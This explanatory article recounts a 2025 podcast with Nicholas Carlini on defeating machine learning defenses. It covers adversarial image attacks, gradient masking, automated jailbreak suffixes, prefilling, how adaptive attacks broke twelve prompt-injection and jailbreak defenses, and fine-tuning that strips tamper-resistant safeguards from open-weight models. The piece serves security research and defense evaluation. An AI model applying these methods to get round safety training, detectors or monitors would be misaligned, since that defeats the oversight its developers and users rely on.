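# Nicholas Carlini on defeating AI defenses: the 2025 Future of Life Institute Podcast special

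## What is the episode, and what does it mean to attack an AI model?

The Future of Life Institute's *Special* (2025), subtitled *Defeating AI Defenses*, is a podcast episode about how people attack machine learning models and why published defenses tend to fail. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, republished the conversation on 21 March 2025. It first came out on 27 February as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* (2025). Nathan Labenz, who hosts that podcast, interviews Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has spent nearly a decade breaking machine learning systems to test their security.

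Carlini argues that attacking a model is easier than defending it, because the attacker needs only one success and can study the finished defense first. He says most defenses that look strong have made a model's errors harder for attackers to find but have not removed them. In his view, nobody yet knows how to publish a model's weights and still keep people from retraining it for harm. He therefore thinks companies should assume that models will make mistakes, and build the software around them so that one mistake does little damage. Whatever policy lawmakers choose, he thinks they should not base it on protections that don't work.

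Labenz wanted above all to draw out Carlini's "habits of mind", the mental models and hunches that have made him so good at defeating AI defenses. He hoped the episode would inform policymakers facing hard trade-offs and lead a few talented listeners to take up the work themselves. The episode therefore focuses on one expert's intuitions, which are harder to check than his papers, and Carlini admits that he can't fully explain where some of them come from.

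Carlini earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018, then joined Google Brain, which later merged into Google DeepMind. Much of his work demonstrates risks that had been theoretical. In 2020, he and two colleagues copied a neural network's parameters almost exactly, just by sending it queries. In 2021, he and a large group of co-authors got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce hundreds of pieces of its training data, some of them personal information. Later he bought expired web domains that popular image datasets still pointed to, gaining control of 0.01% of each dataset.

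Labenz had heard in an episode of another podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), that Carlini had published more attacks on defenses than the rest of the field combined. Carlini says this was "probably" true as of the year before, but only for adversarial-example defenses for image classifiers, and only if you compare the number of defenses broken in papers he co-wrote with the number broken in everyone else's. He attributes this mostly to enjoying the work and getting to it before other people do. He also plays down his 21 papers of 2024, saying that he advised students on many of them and thinks of perhaps three as his own.

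Between the two releases he changed jobs. As Carlini wrote in *Career Update* (2025), posted on 5 March, he was leaving DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His stated reasons concern publication. He believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without a press release's puff or a lawyer's hedging. DeepMind's leadership, he wrote, did not share these beliefs, and getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders have only his side and not much of that. People at every level of Anthropic had told him that they treat safety work as research to be published, though he added that one should never trust a company completely. (The Future of Life Institute still introduced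 him as a DeepMind researcher two weeks later. He outstayed the year: in April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was still calling him Anthropic's.)

### Loss, gradient and threat model

An image classifier is, in effect, a very long formula. Its input is a list of numbers, three per pixel for a color image, and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each label it can give. The formula also contains weights, often millions of them, which are numbers that training adjusts.

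A loss function measures how far the model's output is from a chosen target. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. For a picture of a panda, the loss is about 0.01 if the model gives "panda" a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 if it gives 1%. The gradient is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and a small change in the opposite direction lowers it. During training, a computer calculates the gradient with respect to the weights, adjusts them slightly to lower the loss, and repeats.

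An attacker can use the same method as training, but keep the weights fixed and change the input to raise the loss. This requires no new mathematics, and ordinary training software can do the calculation.

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change and what they want. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) assumed an attacker who has full access to the network, including its weights, and can slightly alter an image to make the network give it a label the attacker chose. They pointed out that an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and transfer the result to the original.

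The main attacks are easiest to tell apart by what the attacker can change. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini's example in *The Adversarial Mind* is a sticker that makes a classifier read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed sign. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who can type anything and wants an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. They control only some of the material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and hide instructions in it that make the model act against the user's wishes.

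Data poisoning happens earlier: the attacker plants material in the training data, then has to wait for someone to train on it. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the attacker can change the weights directly. This is the broadest power an attacker can have, because the refusals a model learned in training are stored only in its weights, and more training can change them.

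*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks in more detail. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of how the model learns. It also has a class for attacks on privacy, where Carlini's extraction of training data from GPT-2 belongs.

### An objective and an optimizer

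Labenz asked Carlini how he organizes all these attacks. Carlini set aside jailbreaks that a person types by hand, which resemble talking a human being into something and which he says he doesn't yet know how to think about. In nearly every other attack, he said, the attacker chooses an objective and an optimizer. The objective is a number that tracks how well the attack is going, and the optimizer is a procedure for pushing that number in the right direction. The optimizer adjusts the colors of the sticker in the stop sign attack, the planted training example in poisoning, and the weights in an attack on an open-weight model.

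Carlini mainly advises attackers to prefer the simplest objective. He says a simple one gets them about 90% of the way and makes it easy to see why an attack failed. A more refined objective might raise the success rate from 95% to 98%, which hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a defense works.

Carlini's own early work went the other way. Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen label, so they minimized a sum of two terms:

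size of the change + c · f(changed image)

The function f falls to zero or below exactly when the model gives the chosen label, and the constant c sets how much weight f gets relative to the size of the change. Among the seven versions of f tested, the best and worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the adversarial examples. The worst was cross-entropy, the version earlier papers had suggested most often. Finding a good c took 20 rounds of search of 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps for a single image.

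Ten months later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a much simpler method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They removed the size of the change from the sum and set a fixed limit on it instead. The attacker can make any change within that limit and tries to increase the loss as much as possible. Carlini thinks this gets 99% of the result, and he calls it "the right way of doing it".

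### From one step to many

The plainer method grew out of an even simpler one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had introduced the fast gradient sign method, which fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

x is the original image, L is the loss for its correct label, ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, and x′ is the adversarial example. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. To get one particular wrong label, an attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts instead of adding, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and his co-authors changed a classifier's label for an image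 from "panda" to "gibbon" with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change in pixel value that an ordinary digital image can store.

Such small changes can be enough because their effects add up. In a model that just multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε · m · n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels contains about 268,000 numbers, so if the average weight size is 0.01, an ε of 0.007 moves the total by nearly 19, though nobody could see the difference. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

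Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the trick also works on real networks because designers keep them close to linear, and so enough like simple sums, to make them easy to train. Their results supported this. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one step with an ε of 0.25 made a stronger type of network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

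A single step relies on the gradient at the original image being a good guide all the way to the edge of the allowed change, and often it isn't. Projected gradient descent, the method that Mądry and his co-authors used, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any pixel value that has passed the limit back to it. A common limit is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 8, so a value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If α is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value reaches 128 after four steps. The fifth would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128.

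Carlini admits that the limit is artificial, since no real attacker would accept a change of 8 but refuse one of 9. Researchers keep it because it defines the problem clearly and because the problems they actually want to solve are harder.

Carlini and Wagner had already described an attack by Kurakin and colleagues that repeated the step. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than the repeated one. As evidence, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points within the limit for a handful of images, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. The conjecture is still unproven, and its usefulness depends on the gradients that the attacker can get.

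Carlini remembers Mądry's group using the objective he had recommended, but these experiments used cross-entropy, which had come last in his own comparison. Cross-entropy probably did badly there because of the two-term sum. Carlini and Wagner measured its gradient at about a millionth near the original image and about a half near a successful adversarial example, so no single value of c could keep the two terms in balance. Without the second term, there is nothing to balance, and the sign function ignores the size of the gradient anyway, as long as it isn't zero. Simplifying the problem had made the simple objective good enough, which is a fairly strong point in favor of Carlini's advice. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the method as the standard benchmark attack.

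These attacks take little computing time. Carlini says the fast gradient sign method takes one gradient step and "essentially" no time. Projected gradient descent takes between 10 and 1,000 steps; about 10 are enough against an undefended model, and 10 to 100 against most defended ones. Attacks that optimize text take an hour or two, because a word can't be changed by 8/255 as a pixel can, so the search has to swap whole pieces of text and test the results. Even that takes far less computing than training a model. For images, Carlini often runs the full 1,000 steps, which takes a minute or two on a model of reasonable size, to be sure he hasn't stopped too early and mistaken an unfinished attack for a working defense.

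## Why do published defenses of image classifiers keep being broken?

Carlini attributes this partly to two general advantages that attackers have. They need only one success, which he considers the main reason, and they move second. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said that an attacker can spend six months on a single finished defense, using everything the field has learned in the meantime. He only has to beat the defense in front of him. He doubts he could write an attack that works against every possible defense, and he thinks a defense that stops every attack almost certainly exists. He can also rely on intuition, because if it is wrong he can try another attack, whereas a defender who overlooks one attack has lost.

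Data poisoning can reverse the usual order of defense and attack. The attacker has to put the bad material online first, and the company that later trains on it can then choose its filters and training method. Carlini thinks defense may be a little easier than attack in that case, though he finds it hard to say.

Carlini attributes perhaps half of the problem to motivation. People who have spent six months building a defense badly want it to work, and they gain nothing by breaking it, since nobody accepts a paper that presents an idea and then shows that it fails. Companies deal with this by having a separate team attack the defense.

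### Defensive distillation

These reasons would apply to almost any kind of security. Carlini's more specific finding is that when an image classifier looks robust, its designers have usually just made the loss hard to optimize. This is called gradient masking. The defense makes gradients useless to attackers without removing the classifier's errors, so attacks that rely on gradients fail and the designers report that the model is safe.

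An early example is defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The defense changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns a raw score for each class into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

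Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, and T is a constant called the temperature, normally 1. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image (for example, 80% a 7 and 20% a 1). The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

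During training, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. When the temperature is set back to 1, the scores stay that large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured an average score size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

Suppose an ordinary network scores the right digit 3 points above a wrong one. The wrong digit is then e⁻³ times as probable as the right one, or about 5%. In the distilled network the gap is 300 and the ratio is e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. The usual 32-bit format can't hold a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The right digit gets a probability of exactly 1, and the loss and its gradient are exactly 0, so the attack has no direction to follow. The 64-bit format can hold positive numbers as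 small as about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so it can store the ratio. Carlini says that calculating the gradients in 64 bits would have been enough to break the defense.

In their 2016 attack on distillation, Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 before the softmax and made two other small changes. The success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and the attack changed less than 5% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection. In a longer paper that year, they used stronger attacks that succeeded every time, and raising the temperature did not force them to make larger changes to the image.

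Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that defensive distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack. It did so even when the attacker divided the scores first, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. That hardly matters for security when other attacks always succeed. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defense and proposed a variant.

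Carlini concludes that designers often tell a nice story about why their defense works, here that a teacher makes a student more robust, when the real reason is something else. This is a little unfair to Papernot and colleagues. They had noticed that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and gave this as the explanation for their results, but they mistook this masking of the gradients for robustness.

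### From nine defenses to Sabre

Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, checked how common the problem was. They examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly.

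Some defenses cleaned up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. The attackers ran this step normally to get the model's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing. This approximation works because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original. Other defenses added randomness, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Others sent the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded, so the attackers rewrote the problem to avoid the chain.

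Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one, or an attacker failing even when allowed to change the image without limit. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat a clean result on this list as proof, although the list doesn't cover every kind of masking.

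Reviewers could also miss signs of a flawed evaluation. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a top security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre, by Diallo and Patras. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini pointed out that on one set of speech recordings the defended model was more accurate under attack (up to 95.7%) than without one (83.6%). The Sabre paper also reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by half its full range, enough to turn any picture solid gray. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist and screenshots of the paper, and it spotted both problems.

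Breaking Sabre took him an hour or two. Sabre cleans up the image before classifying it, and its test code calculated the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing, which is the trick Athalye and colleagues had invented for steps without a usable gradient. Sabre's cleaning step had a usable gradient, so the trick threw away good information. Carlini took it out by changing one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. (In the interview he blamed a saturated softmax, or perhaps rounding. The first flaw was neither, though rounding came in with the repairs.)

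Diallo and Patras then released three revised versions. The first added a rounding step with a faulty gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples. The second rounded in a way that made the gradient zero. The third removed the rounding, and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 4%, worse than guessing, by adding a minus sign so that the attack stepped backwards. He needed about one line of code each time. His only partial result was on handwritten digits, where the first revision turned every pixel pure black or white and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. The defense still did worse there than that step alone, which had limited attackers to 13% success in 2017.

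So the defenders got to answer each attack, and it didn't help them. Carlini's point about motivation seems to explain more here than the order of moves does. Diallo and Patras replied that designing attacks specifically against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper and left for future work. They had not tried an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. Carlini answered that hundreds of papers already offer protection against a fixed list of attacks.

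Carlini says none of this takes rare skill. For *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020), he filmed himself, from his first look at the code, attacking a defense that planted "trapdoors" in a network to help detect adversarial examples. He lowered the detector's score to 0.40 after 72 minutes and 0.017 after about two and a half hours, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. He called such work "often a purely mechanical process".

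### Why the errors are there

Gradient masking explains why weak defenses look strong, but not why classifiers are vulnerable to tiny changes. A tiny change can fool a classifier partly because its effects add up across many inputs, which the fast gradient sign method exploits. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and a change of 0.03 to each input, an attacker can move the weighted total by up to 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 3.0. Random changes typically move it by √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.09. The attacker's effect is about 32 times larger, but would be only about three times larger with ten inputs.

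Carlini also explains this geometrically: almost every image lies very close to a boundary where the model's answer changes, but in nearly every direction the boundary is far away. A random search therefore rarely finds the boundary and makes the model look safe, while following the gradient leads almost straight to it. He distrusts any defense justified by a three-dimensional picture, because in three dimensions a random search would soon find the boundary. He also recalls an experiment in which Florian Tramèr, Nicolas Papernot and others repeatedly ruled out the best direction of attack and looked for another at right angles to it. They found dozens that worked, perhaps 50, so blocking a few of them does little to protect a model.

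He admits that this is a loose intuition. It also doesn't explain why people aren't fooled too, since a person looking at the same picture sees just as many pixels. The model must be relying on something that people ignore.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper from Mądry's group, suggests that attacks work by triggering features that really are useful for classifying ordinary pictures. Carlini illustrates this with a classifier that learns to separate dogs from cats. People look at the face, the ears and the general shape. But the training data only label each picture as a dog or a cat, and the fine texture of the fur may separate them perfectly. If an attacker gives the dog cat fur, too subtly for anyone to notice, the model classifies the picture as a cat. It has identified the texture correctly, and nothing in its training indicated that texture shouldn't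 decide the label.

This would explain why compressing a model doesn't make it more robust, since the compressed model still needs those features. It would also explain why training a model to ignore them makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Carlini says the theory has problems and may be wrong, but that following it has led him in the right direction more often than not.

### Adversarial training

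One kind of defense has held up. Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples, training the model to answer them correctly, and repeating this many times. In symbols, the defender looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change δ, within the allowed limit, that most raises the loss L on image x with correct label y. The outer part is ordinary training, which lowers the average (E) of that worst-case loss over the training data. The attack used in training has to be strong. Earlier researchers trained against the one-step attack, and many-step attacks broke the resulting defenses.

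In the 2018 study, both defenses that did not mask gradients used adversarial training. The version by Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, when attacks could change each color value by at most about 8/255 of its range. Carlini now puts the usual figure at 50% to 60%, "maybe 70%", and only for the kind of change that the model was trained on.

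Carlini says this is remarkable progress from zero, and also terrible. If a defense holds 70% of the time, an attacker with four independent tries has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of succeeding at least once. The tries have to be on different images, because an image that has withstood the best attack will probably withstand it again. The 30% failure rate is therefore much more useful to an attacker who can choose among images than to one who needs a particular image misread. Carlini compares the situation to a malware detector that misses one sample in four, which nobody would call good.

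The record has since risen a little. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack, which still gives an attacker with four tries a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. An older copy of the leaderboard, in a test prompt on Carlini's website called *Initial Query*, has a best result of 71.07%, from 2023. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's review date from 2024, so either progress has slowed or fewer people are submitting results.

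Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures, as the features theory predicts. The record holder gets 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

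Many newer defenses are adversarial training plus an extra trick. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, the trick adds about five points of accuracy under attack for a small network on CIFAR-10. Carlini believes most such claims and doesn't test them, since he might at best lower the accuracy by a few points. He instead attacks defenses that look strange, which he says inflates his success rate, so his record doesn't show what share of all defenses would fail. The 2018 study is better evidence because it covered every defense at one conference that met its criteria, but there were only nine, and the study is eight years old.

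### Are people any harder to fool?

Labenz felt he was more robust than the models, and Carlini agreed, at least about today's attacks. An attacker may need about a thousand queries to fool a neural network, and Carlini doesn't think that showing him a thousand pictures would turn up one that fooled him. But nobody has tried the strongest attacks on a person, because nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain.

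Adversarial images can also mislead people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people were briefly shown images altered to fool many computer vision models. The alterations influenced what people said they saw. As Carlini remembers it, the images appeared for 100 milliseconds and misled people more often than random noise of the same size. One explanation he offers is that people with more time also use context, such as having just seen the animal walk like a cat. But he thinks people in deep learning like drawing analogies with the brain without knowing any biology. He assumes his own are probably wrong and doesn't base results on them.

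Researchers can compare people and models without a theory of the brain. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four adversarially trained models. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, these models keep 42% to 62% accuracy under attacks limited to 4/255. The researchers generated 1,008 images that each made two of the models disagree, with one labeling the image a lion, for example, and the other a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each model's label predicted it about half the time.

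The average has to be half, because exactly one model in each pair can agree with the person. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training may have taught these models to ignore the fur, but they still don't classify images the way people do.

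## Do the safeguards of language models fail in the same way?

They mostly do. Researchers test a safeguard against old or weak attacks and report that it works, then someone defeats it with an attack designed for it. The attacks are different, though. The best way to fool an image classifier is a short program that follows the gradient, but people writing prompts by hand have often done better against language models than any program.

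### Getting the model to agree

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which Carlini co-wrote mostly as an adviser, applied the image attacks' approach to chatbots. The attacker adds a string of text, called an adversarial suffix, to a request that the model would normally refuse. A program searches for the suffix, so the attacker again needs an objective and an optimizer.

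The obvious objective would be the forbidden answer itself, but an attacker who already had the answer wouldn't need the model. Another option is to steer the model's internal activity away from refusal. Researchers have since tried this, but Carlini thinks it too complicated for a first attempt. The 2023 attack aimed only at the first few words of the answer. The program looks for a suffix s that lowers

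L(s) = −log p(agreeing opening | request + s)

where p is the probability that the model begins by agreeing to help. This is cross-entropy again, with an agreeing opening as the target. A language model writes by continuing the text so far, so once it has agreed, it usually goes on to answer.

The search is slow because attackers can't adjust text gradually, as they can pixels. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The gradient only roughly indicates which token swaps are worth testing. Carlini says the attack worked partly because the team used far more computing power than earlier researchers had. The team wanted a universal jailbreak, a single suffix that works on many forbidden requests. Some suffixes also worked on models whose weights the team had never seen.

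### Why do people do better?

Carlini told Labenz in the Cognitive Revolution interview that people at a keyboard still often get past defenses that stop these programs, and that he didn't know why. To a computer security researcher this seems normal, because people find bugs by playing with software, not by running gradient descent on its code. But a language model is also a mathematical function with gradients, and an attack that uses them ought to be at least as strong as one that treats the model like a person.

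Labenz suggested an analogy with catching a ball, which people do without calculating its path because their intuitive physics is good enough. They may have a similar intuition for social situations that carries over to models that learned from human writing. Mathematical attacks might eventually do as well or better, but take longer. Carlini found this entirely reasonable but had no results that would test it.

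*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provided some evidence eight months later. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used gradients, as in 2023, and two methods in which a language model writes the attacks. In one, reinforcement learning rewards the model for attacks that make progress. In the other, the model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. The team also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand.

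On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, and the rewriting program succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program. Comparing the programs with each other may be more relevant to Labenz's idea. The team still found gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommends methods that work directly with text, although gradient attacks succeeded 96% of the time against one defense. A language model has learned from human writing too, so it may have some of the intuition Labenz had in mind.

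### Twelve defenses

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

| What the designers did | Defense | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trained the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
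| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Added a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hid a test from the attacker | Data Sentinel | every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

The gap comes largely from how the designers tested their defenses. Many reused a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, reported a 2% success rate on a standard set of prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of testing worse than what researchers did for image classifiers a decade ago.

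The designers who trained their models on known attacks mostly collected those attacks beforehand, and their models didn't learn to resist new ones. Successful adversarial training for images instead generates new attacks as the model learns.

The MELON defense runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model still takes the same actions, such as sending an email, MELON attributes them to instructions in the material the model read. An attack designed without knowledge of this check succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker knew the design, the rate rose to 95%, because the attacker's program found instructions that took effect only in the first run.

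Nasr and colleagues gave themselves a lot of computing power to find out whether they could break each defense, not how efficiently. They argue that nobody should call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can beat it in a day. That is a fair standard for a claim of security, but a weak defense may still stop people with little time or skill. The attacks on detectors also used the detector's confidence score as feedback, which a real service could withhold. Because the team followed each original paper's own tests, the rates can't be used to rank the defenses, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it the best of the twelve.

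Carlini was equally unsurprised by another result Labenz raised, in which attackers kept evading detectors that monitor a model's internal activity, even after dozens of rounds of retraining.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

An attacker can remove an open-weight model's ordinary refusal training without a clever prompt. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, can do this within a few steps. A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to survive fine-tuning.

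*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which trains a model so that harmful text produces internal activity close to random noise. This should leave little information that an attacker could use to restore harmful behavior. The designers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR, which is adversarial training with fine-tuning as the attack. The defender looks for weights θ that solve

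min over θ of λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned it. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low if the model is still bad at the dangerous subject after the attack, and E averages this loss over many simulated attacks. L_retain is low if the model keeps its other abilities, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses. To restrict dangerous knowledge, the designers chose an L_TR that is lowest when the model is only guessing, giving every possible next token the same probability.

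In the revised version of the TAR paper, the undefended model answered 70.5% of a set of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks. Models with other safeguards went back above 61% when attacked. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

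Carlini then helped a group of students test both methods. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) first reran the designers' own attacks with the training examples in a different random order. At two of the three training speeds, the attacker's best of five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended one. Against TAR, the attacker's best of five runs raised biosecurity accuracy above 60% for all three attacks they repeated, whereas Tamirisa and his co-authors had reported no more than about 45% for any of them. The attacker's best run is the one that matters because an attacker can repeat an attack until it works.

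Averages can hide this. TAR's designers originally reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. A less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, largely broke the defense, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks and so barely affected the mean.

TAR also had side effects. The first released model's score on the biosecurity questions rose from about 25% to over 45% when the testers simply put the questions in the model's usual chat format. The second release fixed this, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It solved 4.8% of a set of school math problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

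TAR seems to have resisted some attacks by hindering the optimizer, as gradient masking does in image classifiers, without removing the harmful knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that the gradients became enormous in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they made the start of training gentler, the attack worked much more consistently. RepNoise hadn't removed the knowledge either, since fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behavior.

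Carlini's explanation in the interview was that TAR's designers had trained against a one-step attack, as in the earliest and weakest adversarial training. He had the number of steps wrong, since TAR's simulated attackers take 64, and the resistance carries over to attacks several times longer. But his broader point holds up fairly well. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64, the resistance lasted longer, which suggests that the strength of the training attack limits the defense.

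They also responded to the evaluation, tracing the chat-format problem to biology material that had got into the data meant to preserve other abilities. They confirmed that results at 1,000 steps depend on the order of the training examples, and found a software bug that had reused the training orders in their original tests. They maintain that TAR withstands nearly all their attacks for 500 steps, but now claim resistance to hundreds of steps rather than up to 5,000. They also showed that they could patch a known weakness by including one troublesome attack in training, which cut the accuracy that attack recovered from 58.7% to 29.7%.

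This is real progress over earlier safeguards, but someone able to run 500 steps of fine-tuning can usually run 1,000. Attackers may not need to fine-tune at all. In 2026, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reported two attacks that use very little computing power and no gradients, and that raised success rates against such defenses from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. One of them, prefilling, supplies the opening of the model's answer directly, whereas the 2023 attacks had to search for a suffix that would produce it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a test, since people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts and internal activity.

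### Knowledge the model never had

RepNoise and TAR both try to make a model lose something it has already learned, which researchers call unlearning. Carlini doubts that this works against an attacker. An edit may change a model's answers to ordinary questions but be so shallow that a little fine-tuning undoes it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around an ability, which an attacker can remove.

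The alternative is to leave the subject out of the training data from the start. Carlini calls this "in some sense" provably correct, because a model that has never seen his social security number can't just produce it. But he raises three problems. First, a clever model might work out part of what is missing. Older social security numbers followed rules about place of birth, so it could perhaps infer his first five digits. Second, a capable model could learn the subject from its prompt. Google's Gemini, given a book about a language with almost no speakers, could do the exercises in it, so a model trained without any biology might learn it from a textbook. Third, a model that knows nothing about weapons or death has no reason to refuse a request for a bomb.

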